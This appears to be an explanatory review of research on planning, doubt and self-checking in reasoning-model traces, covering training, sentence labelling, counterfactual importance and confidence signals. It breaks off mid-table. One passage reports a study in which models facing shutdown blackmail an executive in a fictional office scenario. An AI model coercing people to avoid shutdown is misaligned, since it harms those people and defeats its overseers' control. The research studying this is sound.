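# Fragility of Planning and Uncertainty Management in Reasoning Language Models

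## Planning, doubt and checking in a model's written reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long working before it gives its answer. Early examples were OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. The working is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In it, the model states plans, does calculations, expresses doubt, goes back over earlier steps and sometimes changes approach.

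These habits resemble those of a careful person, and they seem to help reasoning models solve problems that ordinary language models can't. They also give a reader something to inspect. Both advantages shrink if the habits depend on incidental conditions, for example if a model double-checks its algebra when a problem stands alone but not when the same problem follows unrelated text. Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments to find out how often this happens.

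### How training produces long traces

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a very simple version of the method. They took a base model, which had only learned to continue text, and applied reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a reward. Simple rules set the reward. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one. For a coding problem, it ran the model's code on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to outputs that put the working and the answer in their proper places, regardless of what the working said.

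The preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the arithmetic. For each question the model writes 16 outputs. The algorithm then converts the reward *r* of each output into an "advantage":

advantage = (*r* − mean reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16

Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, and leave the formatting reward aside. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right output has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. That number applies to the whole output. If the four right outputs happen to contain more rechecking than the twelve wrong ones, rechecking becomes more common, although nobody asked for it. (If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the question teaches the model nothing.)

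Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum output length, so the earlier limit had apparently been holding the model back.

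Longer reasoning gives a model more computation, because it performs a roughly fixed amount per token, and lets later steps draw on any result already written. It also leaves room to notice a mistake or try a second method. These are good reasons to expect longer reasoning to help, but length alone is not enough to improve accuracy. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) describes attempts to encourage longer responses directly. The responses got longer, but accuracy fell under most of the schemes, and fewer responses reached an answer.

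What fills the space matters more, as Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, showed with two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target (from 25, 30, 3 and 4, make 32: (30 − 25 + 3) × 4). Under identical training Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Even before training, Qwen's outputs had contained far more of four habits:

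- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that fails
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Gandhi and colleagues then briefly trained Llama on example traces that displayed the habits, after which reinforcement learning brought it level with Qwen. When the examples instead contained placeholder tokens of the same length, Llama reached only roughly 30 to 35%. Examples that displayed the habits but ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, though this result comes from a single puzzle and very small models.

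### Eight kinds of sentence

Researchers count such habits by splitting a trace into pieces and labeling each piece by its function. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) sorts sentences into eight types. The table applies these types to an invented trace for the question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5?"

| | Sentence in the trace | Type | What the type covers |
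|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to count the numbers up to 100 that 3 or 5 divides. | Problem setup | Reading or rephrasing the problem |
| 2 | I'll count the multiples of each and add the two counts. | Plan generation | Stating or choosing what to do next |
| 3 | The number of multiples of k up to n is n/k, rounded down. | Fact retrieval | Recalling facts, formulas or details of the problem |
| 4 | That gives 33 + 20 = 53. | Active computation | Calculation and algebra |
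| 5 | Wait, I've counted numbers like 15 twice. | Uncertainty management | Doubt, re-evaluation, backtracking |
| 6 | I should subtract the multiples of 15. | Plan generation | |
| 7 | There are 6 of those, and 53 − 6 = 47. | Active computation | |
| 8 | So 33 multiples of 3 and 20 of 5, less 6 shared, leaves 47. | Result consolidation | Gathering or summarising results |
| 9 | Check up to 15: 5 + 3 − 1 = 7, and listing them also gives seven. | Self-checking | Verifying an earlier step or a candidate answer |
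| 10 | The answer is 47. | Final answer emission | Stating the final answer |

Bogdan and colleagues labelled the sentences in 20 traces from one mid-sized model working on hard mathematics problems. Active computation made up 32.7% of the sentences and fact retrieval 20.1%. Plan generation made up 15.5% and uncertainty management 14.0%, so nearly 30% of the sentences guided the work.

The scheme derives from the one Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) present in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*. They compared 100 traces from DeepSeek-R1 with 100 answers from GPT-4o, an ordinary model, and identified six behaviours: initialising, deduction, adding knowledge, testing examples, estimating uncertainty and backtracking. Their list has no type for planning or for checking in general. Bogdan and colleagues have a type for each, and combine doubt and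 backtracking into one. Gandhi's four habits come from an earlier, separate list that overlaps with Bogdan's. Verification is close to self-checking and subgoal setting is close to plan generation, but backward chaining has no type of its own. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) list all of the eight types except self-checking, so "uncertainty management" may not cover quite the same sentences in their counts as in Bogdan's.

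Bogdan and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the sentences. They gave it the problem, the whole trace and a one-line definition of each type, and it could assign several labels to a sentence or mark it "unknown". Some sentences fit more than one type. Sentence 6 in the table is a plan, but the instructions also put "proposing alternative plans" under uncertainty management, so it would be hard to call either label wrong. Sentence 5 expresses doubt and also catches an error, which is the purpose of checking. Some newer instructions try to settle such cases by rule. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), which still uses Gandhi's habits, counts testing a result as verification and changing course after a failed test as backtracking.

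Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes missed behaviours and sometimes marked ones that were not there. How often this happens varies a lot with the set-up. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol chose among six labels and matched the majority of human annotators on 90.9% of passages. It agreed with individual annotators more often than they agreed with each other (76.0% against 63.2%), and its few misses were on passages at the borders between reasoning, planning, verification and finalising. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5 chose among eight labels and matched the human majority on 76.2%. Agreement was worst in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), which used logs of models carrying out tasks. Across 56 steps, the labelling model marked planning in 22 and a human annotator marked it in 11. Their kappa was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance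 agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Very high agreement also deserves some suspicion. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.909 out of 1 for its labels, but the annotator corrected the model's labels instead of labeling from scratch, which probably raised the score. The same check found disagreements about where one unit of reasoning ends and the next begins.

A labeller that marks too much text as planning will usually do so in every condition, so the difference between two conditions is more reliable than either percentage alone. This may not hold if a change between conditions alters how the model phrases things, because the labeller's errors may then change too.

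### What reasoning training adds

Venhoff and colleagues compared five reasoning models with five ordinary ones on 100 varied tasks. The reasoning models averaged 27.6 sentences per response and the ordinary models 14.4. Reasoning models spent a larger share of their sentences on backtracking, uncertainty and testing examples, and a smaller share on recalled knowledge. Deduction took up a similar share in both. The experiment capped responses at 1,000 tokens, so these averages probably understate the difference in length. Bogdan's traces, on harder problems, averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

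In a larger and newer comparison, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern. They labelled 15,282 responses from 15 small models on text and image problems. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21–55% of the reasoning models' responses, depending on the benchmark, against 3–15% for ordinary models. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 25–85% of the reasoning models' responses, against 4–28% for ordinary models. Planning was about equally common in both groups on two of the text benchmarks (87–91% against 84–92%). That last result is weaker than it looks, because the label records only whether a response contains any planning, so it cannot show whether reasoning models plan more when nearly every response contains some.

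The five reasoning models in Venhoff's comparison had learned by imitating traces from the full DeepSeek-R1, and this may matter. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences by the model's internal activity, partly because they consider hand-made lists subjective, which gave 5 to 15 categories per model. They then built hybrids in which the base model writes the text and a signal from the reasoning model determines when to steer it towards one of the categories. The hybrids closed roughly 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning model had learned by reinforcement learning, but 11% when it had learned by imitation.

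Reinforcement learning therefore seems mostly to teach a model *when* to use habits it already has, which fits what Gandhi and colleagues saw in Qwen. A learned rule about when to check could plausibly fail in unfamiliar settings, although the experiments with the hybrids did not test this.

### Fragility and how to test for it

A behaviour is fragile if it weakens or disappears under a change that should not affect how the problem is solved. A model that checks less on an easier problem is therefore adapting, and Guo and colleagues count it in DeepSeek-R1's favour that it spends fewer tokens on simple tasks, although it still overthinks some of them. Checking is fragile if the model does less of it when the same problem follows irrelevant text, such as pages of Shakespeare. Rodionov and colleagues found that irrelevant context does suppress checking, and they use "fragile" in this sense.

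Fragility in this sense does not necessarily mean wrong answers. How often a behaviour occurs, whether it helps, and whether the final answer is right can each change independently. Gandhi and colleagues noticed that Qwen, late in its training, stopped remarking that a sum was too high and simply tried combinations until one worked. A count of its verification sentences would fall, even though the model was solving more puzzles than before.

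A behaviour can also be frequent without being useful, so counting how often a model writes "wait" does not show whether its checking worked. Nyandwi and colleagues drew eight responses to each of 250 mathematics problems from two versions of one small model, and compared responses to the same problem with and without each behaviour. Responses containing a self-correction were more accurate, by 27 percentage points in the reasoning version and 8 points in the ordinary version. Reasoning training greatly increases expressions of uncertainty, but in the reasoning version accuracy was almost the same with or without them. GPT-4o saw the correct answers while labelling the responses, which may have biased the labels. The study also includes a category for lucky guesses, where wrong reasoning ends in a right answer, so an accuracy score cannot show that a model still checks its work.

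Testers can intervene in five places:

- **The text around the problem.** Rodionov and colleagues posed the same problem alone, together with a second problem, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, and as the second question in a conversation.
- **The trace.** A tester can cut a trace at some point and generate many continuations, or rollouts, from there. This is resampling, and Bogdan and colleagues use it to measure a sentence's counterfactual importance, meaning how far the final answers shift when a sentence with another meaning takes its place. In thought injection the tester inserts text that the model did not write and lets it continue.
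- **The activations**, the numbers that a model computes internally as it writes. Venhoff and colleagues averaged them over passages that show a behaviour, subtracted the overall average, and added the resulting vector back while the model was writing. Adding the vector for backtracking produced more backtracking, and subtracting it produced less. This is steering.
- **The weights**, the stored numbers that training sets. A tester can delete some of them, train the model further, or compare versions saved at different stages of training.
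- **The names in the problem.** In a puzzle about stacking blocks, random strings can replace "block" and "stack" while every rule stays the same. This is obfuscation.

Not all of these are tests of fragility in the strict sense. A steering vector is meant to change the behaviour, and it mainly reveals how the behaviour works. A model should react when a wrong step is injected into its reasoning, so the worrying result is that nothing changes.

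All five need a paired comparison that uses the same problems in both conditions. Across all the text benchmarks in Nyandwi's data, responses that expressed uncertainty were right 13.9 percentage points less often than the rest. Hard problems produce both more doubt and more wrong answers, so this gap alone can't show that doubt does harm. When responses to the same problem were compared, almost all of the gap disappeared for the reasoning model. Comparing two sets of different problems could produce a spurious "loss of checking" in the same way.

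Even on the same problem, traces from two conditions can differ by chance, because a model usually writes a different trace each time it runs. Rodionov and colleagues therefore ran 30 of their problems 50 times in each of two conditions. A change of context might also affect checking indirectly, by altering the early part of the trace. To separate this from a direct effect, they took nearly finished traces, removed the last 64 tokens and resampled the ending under different contexts, so that the trace up to the cut was identical. Bogdan and colleagues used only problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, because a change in reasoning is unlikely to show up in the answers to problems that a model always or never gets right.

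## How much planning and doubt affect the final answer

When a reasoning model writes "wait, let me check", it may go on to change its answer, or it may have settled on that answer long before, so that the check has no effect. A step is load-bearing if the final answer depends on it, and decorative if removing it would change little. Researchers disagree about how many plans and doubts are load-bearing, partly because they measure influence in different ways.

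### Two measures of a sentence's influence

The 20 traces that Bogdan and colleagues labelled came from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The set includes one trace that reached the right answer and one that reached a wrong answer for each of ten problems from MATH, a standard set of hard mathematics questions. Bogdan and colleagues measured each sentence's influence in two ways.

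The older way to measure a sentence's effect on the final answer is to force an early answer. The tester cuts the trace after a sentence, appends the opening of a final answer, and lets the model complete it. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times at each sentence and compared the answers just before the sentence with those just after it. Calculations shifted the answers most, which is unsurprising because a calculation often produces the number the model would give if it had to stop there.

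Forcing the model to answer early can understate a plan's effect, which may not be visible until the model carries the plan out. If a plan in sentence 13 reliably leads to a calculation that yields the right answer in sentence 41, forced answers will stay wrong for most of the sentences in between, and the whole effect will be attributed to the calculation.

The second measure, counterfactual importance, avoids this by letting the model finish. Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 rollouts from just after each sentence, and 100 from just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence in its place. The importance of the sentence is then:

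importance(*Sᵢ*) = KL( *p*(*A′* | *Tᵢ* ≉ *Sᵢ*) ‖ *p*(*A*) )

- *Sᵢ* is the original sentence at position *i*, and *Tᵢ* is the sentence that the model writes there on a new attempt.
- *A* is the final answer of a rollout that keeps *Sᵢ*, and *A′* is the final answer of a rollout that contains *Tᵢ* instead.
- *p* is the distribution of final answers, meaning the share of rollouts that end in each one.
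- The bar means "given that", and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". Only rollouts with a truly different replacement count.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For distributions *P* and *Q*, it is the sum over all answers *a* of *P*(*a*) × ln(*P*(*a*) ÷ *Q*(*a*)).

Suppose 80% of the rollouts that keep a sentence give the right answer and 20% give one particular wrong answer, while without the sentence the split is 30% to 70%. The importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.58. If the split without the sentence were 75% to 25%, the importance would be less than 0.01. The score measures the size of a shift but not its direction, so a sentence that leads the model into a mistake can score as high as one that corrects a mistake.

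Bogdan and colleagues filtered for replacements with a different meaning by using a small embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its content. They excluded a rollout if the original and the replacement had a similarity of 0.8 or more, on a scale where 1 means the same. Since 0.8 was the median, this removed about half of the replacements. Without the filter, many comparisons would have been between a sentence and its own paraphrase.

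### The base-16 example

One of the ten problems asks how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, but the leading 6 is 0110, and its initial zero is dropped, so it contributes only three. Counting four bits for all five digits gives the plausible but wrong answer of 20.

The model falls into the trap and reaches the wrong answer, 20, in sentence 8. In sentence 12 it doubts this answer and mentions that a leading zero might affect the count. The doubt alone does not correct the error, as the share of rollouts that end in the right answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. That share jumps at sentence 13, where the model proposes to work out the number in decimal and then see how many bits it requires. No other sentence in the trace has a higher counterfactual importance. Forcing the model to answer at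 sentence 13 does not reveal this improvement, because the model has not yet calculated anything new.

Bogdan and colleagues list five other sentences that the model wrote at this position on new attempts. In two of them, the model planned to convert the whole number, either to decimal or step by step, and both led to the correct answer, 19. The other three led to wrong answers. In one, the model wrote the first digit as 0110, which led to a wrong answer even though it shows the uncounted zero. In another, the model converted the first few digits, and in the last it only proposed to think about the conversion.

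In the rest of the successful trace, the model mostly carries out the plan. The number is 419,430 in decimal, which lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), so it needs 19 bits. The model then identifies the conflict with its earlier figure of 20, repeats the conversion, gets the same result, and suggests that leading zeros do not count. It still goes back and forth for several sentences before settling on an answer.

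The doubt in sentence 12 did affect the later working, although it took a plan to change the likely answer. In a third kind of test, Bogdan and colleagues stopped all later text from drawing on a chosen sentence and recorded how the model's predictions changed. Blocking sentence 12 had a marked effect on sentence 43, which restates the new result of 19 just before the model remarks on the conflict, and on sentence 66, which explains the conflict.

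### Results across the 20 traces

Across all 20 traces, plan generation and uncertainty management had higher counterfactual importance than fact retrieval or calculation. The same was true of a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same ten problems. This is probably because a plan largely determines which calculations follow, while a calculation the model would have done anyway has little effect on the final answer.

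Self-checking had a low average score. It mostly occurs in the second half of a trace, when less remains undecided, and a check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged. The low average is therefore consistent with checks that usually have no effect but occasionally have a large one.

Doubt can also lead to a lot of checking without improving the answer. Another problem asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers 1 to 488. In one trace, the model counted 187 fours and 98 eights, a difference of 89. It had missed a 4 in the units place, and the right answer is 90. It then wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference". This sentence made five later sentences of doubt or checking 25 to 32 percentage points more likely, but the trace still ended in a wrong answer.

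Evidence from inside the model weakly supports the same conclusion. A language model has many attention heads, components that determine which earlier text it draws on at each step. Bogdan and colleagues found "receiver heads" that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Plans, doubts and checks received most of this attention, and calculations received very little. Sentences that received more attention also tended to have larger effects on later sentences under resampling, but the rank correlation averaged only 0.22, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Because this correlation concerns effects on later sentences, it does not directly support the ranking by effect on the answer. Removing 512 receiver heads, over a quarter of all heads, cut accuracy from 64% to 28%, while removing 512 other heads from the same layers cut it to 37%. When 256 heads were removed instead, the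 difference between the two groups was too small to be convincing.

The evidence comes from only ten problems. Some scores are also noisy because the filter can leave fewer than ten different replacements for a sentence. This affects calculations more than plans and doubts, because the model tends to repeat calculations in nearly the same form.

### Changes of strategy that seldom help

A much larger study seems to contradict these findings. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, D'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) searched more than a million traces for reasoning shifts, points where a model switches strategies. They found shifts in about 6.31% of traces. In the smallest model, which supplied most of the data, accuracy was 2.57% for traces with a shift and 16.44% for traces without one.

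The researchers trained three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, with the same kind of reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1, and sampled answers at regular intervals during training. All three worked on mathematics. The smallest also attempted cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free a car. GPT-4o labelled shifts in reasoning, but a trace could count as containing a shift only if it included a cue such as "wait" or "actually".

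The gap between 2.57% and 16.44% is mostly an effect of mixing the tasks. The small model almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle, with or without a shift, and the reported counts imply that these puzzles supplied about 83% of its shifted traces. The results for each task are more informative:

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
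| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | about 0% | about 0% |

In mathematics, the gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to about 8 after controlling for differences between problems. The apparent advantage in crosswords is not statistically significant after the same correction. The remaining 8-point gap does not show that shifts cause errors, since a model may be more likely to change strategy when an attempt is already going badly. Resampling addresses this problem better because both sets of rollouts start from the same text.

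D'Aliberti and Ribeiro define an "Aha!" moment much more strictly. All earlier versions of the model must have nearly always failed the problem and rarely shifted on it, and the current version must do better in traces with a shift than in its traces overall. Only 1.79% of samples qualified.

This definition excludes most of what *Thought Anchors* measures. It does not count habits that a model had before training, although Gandhi and colleagues found that such habits allowed Qwen to improve. It also does not count a change of approach on a problem that earlier versions of the model often solved. Even the broader category of shifts leaves out checks that confirm a result, corrections within the same method, and changes of strategy without a cue word. These exclusions probably explain much of the difference from Nyandwi and colleagues, who found that self-correction was common in reasoning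 models and associated with *higher* accuracy.

Model size could also matter. The main model has 1.5 billion weights and solved only 35% of the mathematics test at the end of training. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro also tested the full DeepSeek-R1, and accuracy was again lower in traces with a shift (20%) than in those without one (54%). But they report a shift rate of 4.96% in one analysis and at most 0.25% in another, and they call the accuracy estimates in the second unstable.

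Reconsideration helped more in their last experiment. They gave the model its problem again with an added instruction to reconsider, and the small model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong. Part of the gain may come from having a second attempt. Still, a model can evidently benefit from reconsidering when told to, even when its unprompted changes of mind do not coincide with success.

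### Decorative steps in larger models

Small models cannot be the whole explanation, because much larger ones also write many steps with little measurable effect. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored steps in eleven models of up to 1.1 trillion weights, including some from 2026. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, forced an early answer, and recorded how far the model's confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

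score = ½ × ( |effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed| )

The second test accounts for steps that may seem unnecessary only because the earlier text already contains the same information. A step counts as decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, an average change of at most half a percentage point. On MATH, about 35% of the steps in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those in Qwen3.6-35B were decorative by this measure.

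Some of these steps were self-checks, and models sometimes failed to use a check that contained the information needed for the right answer. In one illustration, the earlier numbers are wrong and the check is right, but the model still gives the wrong answer. By steering models to use such checks, Zhao and colleagues corrected about 51% of these cases at best.

They could also delete the lowest-scoring half of the steps and keep most of the accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the deleted steps had already influenced the ones that remained. Once the base-16 trace contains the conversion to decimal, deleting the plan to convert would probably not change the answer, even though the model would usually have reached a wrong answer without that plan. The score has the same weakness because it relies on forced answers. It also works by changing numbers, which suits a calculation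 better than a sentence like "let me try another method".

Most of the decorative steps were calculations, but calculations are also the most common kind of step, so this does not show that they are more likely than plans to be decorative. Because calculations make up most of the decorative steps, we can infer little about planning and doubt in particular from a high overall share of decorative steps.

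### Easy and hard problems

These results would be compatible if checks matter on hard problems but do little on easy ones, where the model would have been right anyway. Reasoning models often propose the same answer several times before they stop, so on an easy problem the model may already have the right answer before it checks.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found such a difference in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from a model's activations, and compared it with a second language model that read only the text of the trace. On general-knowledge questions, the probe could identify the answer almost from the start, long before it was clear from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the second model became more accurate at similar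 rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between these rates was 0.417 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227.

Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. This is good evidence that models don't just add them for show. However, Boppana and colleagues got inconsistent results on whether the shift happens at the same moment as the sentence containing one of these expressions, so a particular "wait" may come before or after the actual change.

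Corrupting a model's written reasoning also causes more wrong answers on harder tasks. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) started with problems that Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary model, had answered correctly after writing out its steps. They corrupted one step, removed everything after it and let the model continue. The final answer was wrong in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (school arithmetic), 22.3% on MMLU (general knowledge) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

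These three tests did not all use the same kinds of corruption, so Jia and Mu ran a matched comparison. With the same numerical changes, the error carried through in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic and 64.5% on harder arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar rise with difficulty. The 40.9% figure is probably too high, since human annotators found fewer such errors in a random sample of BIG-Bench Hard than the automatic labels indicated (24% against 44%). The annotators' 24% was still higher than their rates on the other two tests.

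Written steps therefore seem to matter more when the problem is hard for the model. This supports the claim about checks only indirectly, because the corrupted steps were mostly calculations and assertions. A model that follows a corrupted step to a wrong answer has relied on the step but has also failed to catch the error. Checking may therefore be most needed on hard problems and also fail most often there, which would fit the greater losses that Rodionov and colleagues saw on hard problems when irrelevant context was added.

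The study's results for its one reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, are inconclusive. Errors carried through in only 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% of cases on the three tests, and the rate no longer rose steadily with difficulty. But for this model, Jia and Mu altered the explanation written after the reasoning trace, when the model had already done most of its thinking.

### Steps that can replace one another

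A sentence may also seem unimportant because the rest of the trace can make up for its removal. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) point out that a model often writes a removed idea again a few sentences later. Removing the sentence once then appears to have no effect, even though the idea was necessary. They therefore resampled until the idea stopped reappearing, counted the attempts this took (the sentence's resilience), and measured importance only in rollouts where the idea never returned.

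The experiment tested four reasoning models in a fictional office scenario where a model facing shutdown can blackmail an executive. After a single removal, all types of sentence looked about equally important. When the ideas were completely absent, plans stood out as important, while statements about the model's own survival had almost no effect on whether it blackmailed the executive. The scenario tests decisions about what to do, so the result may not apply to mathematics, but it suggests that the original method can underestimate the importance of planning.

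Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found a similar effect in simple addition. To add 467 and 358, a model might first state that 7 + 8 = 15, so the ones digit is 5 and 1 is carried, and then that 6 + 5 + 1 = 12. Dalton stopped Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from attending to the second statement, which uses the carry. This changed the relevant digit only slightly more often than blocking a random passage did. But blocking both statements disrupted the fully trained model significantly more than blocking a random pair did. The model could apparently recover the carry from either statement.

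The double block also disturbed other digits, so losing the carry cannot explain all of the damage. The effect was less certain in an earlier version of the model, from before reinforcement learning, and Dalton found no significant difference between the two versions. Carries are also calculations rather than checks, but if checks overlap in the same way, a trace could lose any one of them safely and still suffer when a change of context suppresses most of them at once.

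## What makes a model check again or stop

When a reasoning model reaches a candidate answer, it can stop or write something like "Wait" and keep reasoning. Recent experiments suggest that this choice depends partly on an internal signal that reflects the model's confidence in the answer. If the model learns how to respond to that signal during training, it could respond badly in conditions that training did not cover.

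### Proposing the same answer again

In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied answer proposals in three models with 32 billion weights each. Answer proposals are sentences that state a candidate answer and where the model could plausibly stop, such as "Therefore, I think the answer is 12" but not "Maybe the answer is 12". The researchers used a labelling model to locate the proposals in more than 9,000 traces from five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

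| | Olmo 3 32B | Qwen 3 32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with only one distinct answer | 84.4% | 89.3% | 87.6% |
| Average number of proposals in those traces | 8.6 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Earlier proposals followed by a word such as "Wait" or "But" | 60.6% | 52.2% | 61.8% |
| Final proposals followed by such a word | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.9% |

The models therefore spend much of their checking on an answer they never change. Harder problems do not always get more checking. In traces with only one distinct answer, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B proposed that answer an average of 6.2 times on school arithmetic problems and 4.7 times on AIME 2026 competition problems.

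Most of this repetition wastes computation but does little harm. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) generated four new continuations from each of 379 points at which a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, already had the right answer. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and at 348 of the points all four continuations kept the right answer. Stopping each trace at the best moment, with the right answer known in advance, would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points but saved 39% of the tokens.

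Models recheck right answers many times, but their failure to correct wrong ones is a bigger problem. Cheng and colleagues had models continue from wrong answers they had proposed, using only problems that the same model had solved in another trace. The models reached the right answer only 16 or 17% of the time.

### A confidence signal that comes before the question

A model could use its confidence to decide whether to check again only if it had some measure of that confidence at the time. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, found such a measure by training probes on the activations of reasoning models. The probes could predict whether an intermediate answer was correct, but the models kept rechecking correct answers that the probes rated as very likely to be correct. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026)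 similarly concludes that models have information about when to stop, and that the usual way of sampling text from them obscures it.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for a rating. But the model might work out the rating only when asked, so the rating might tell us little about what happened earlier. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests this on trivia questions, mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a non-reasoning model. It focuses on the line break just after the answer, where the model has processed its answer but can't use the request for a rating, which comes later.

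Three of their interventions suggest that the model has already computed its confidence by then:

- Steering at the line break raised or lowered the later rating, while steering at the very next token had no effect.
- Copying the activations at the line break from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same.
- Preventing the final position from drawing on the question and answer changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did. Preventing it from drawing on the line break changed about 21%.

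The model seems to assess its answer, store the assessment and retrieve it when asked. The stored assessment reflects more than the probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer. Those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%.

In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, most of the tests again pointed to the line break, but disrupting the activations there had little effect. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning trace containing further copies of the information.

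*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same signal helps a model notice mistakes. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged each answer as right or wrong, and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones.

The signal at the line break was better than the model's stated confidence at predicting which errors the model would detect. The signal also affected the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. When the experimenters scrambled the model's view of its answer, that ability almost disappeared, but restoring the original activations at the line break alone recovered about 74% of it.

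The signal was much worse at predicting whether a correction would succeed. Among wrong answers that the model changed, the signal scored 0.614 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kumaran and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning models use the same signal to trigger backtracking, but this study tested only two ordinary models, which answered without written reasoning.

### Finding a direction for confidence

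Cheng and colleagues tested the link to backtracking in reasoning models. After each answer proposal, they added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They then averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability that the model gave it. Proposals above the median counted as high-confidence and the rest as low-confidence. The confidence direction is a difference of means:

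*v* = (sum of *h*(*p*) over all *p* in *M*⁺) ÷ |*M*⁺| − (sum of *h*(*q*) over all *q* in *M*⁻) ÷ |*M*⁻|

- *M*⁺ is a set of high-confidence proposals and *M*⁻ a set of low-confidence ones.
- |*M*⁺| and |*M*⁻| are the sizes of the sets, here 100 each.
- *h*(*p*) is the list of activations for proposal *p* at one chosen place in the network, recorded at the last token of the added words.

The direction is the average activation when the model states high confidence minus the average when it states low confidence. For comparison, Cheng and colleagues computed a commitment direction, which is the average activation for final proposals minus the average for earlier ones. This time they recorded the activations at the end of the proposal itself.

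They then steered the models by adding or subtracting each direction at a single token. Adding the confidence direction lowered the probability that a backtracking word would come next, and subtracting it raised that probability. The table gives the difference between the two effects for each direction.

| | Backtracking: confidence direction | Backtracking: commitment direction | Stated confidence: confidence direction | Stated confidence: commitment direction |
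|---|---|---|---|---|
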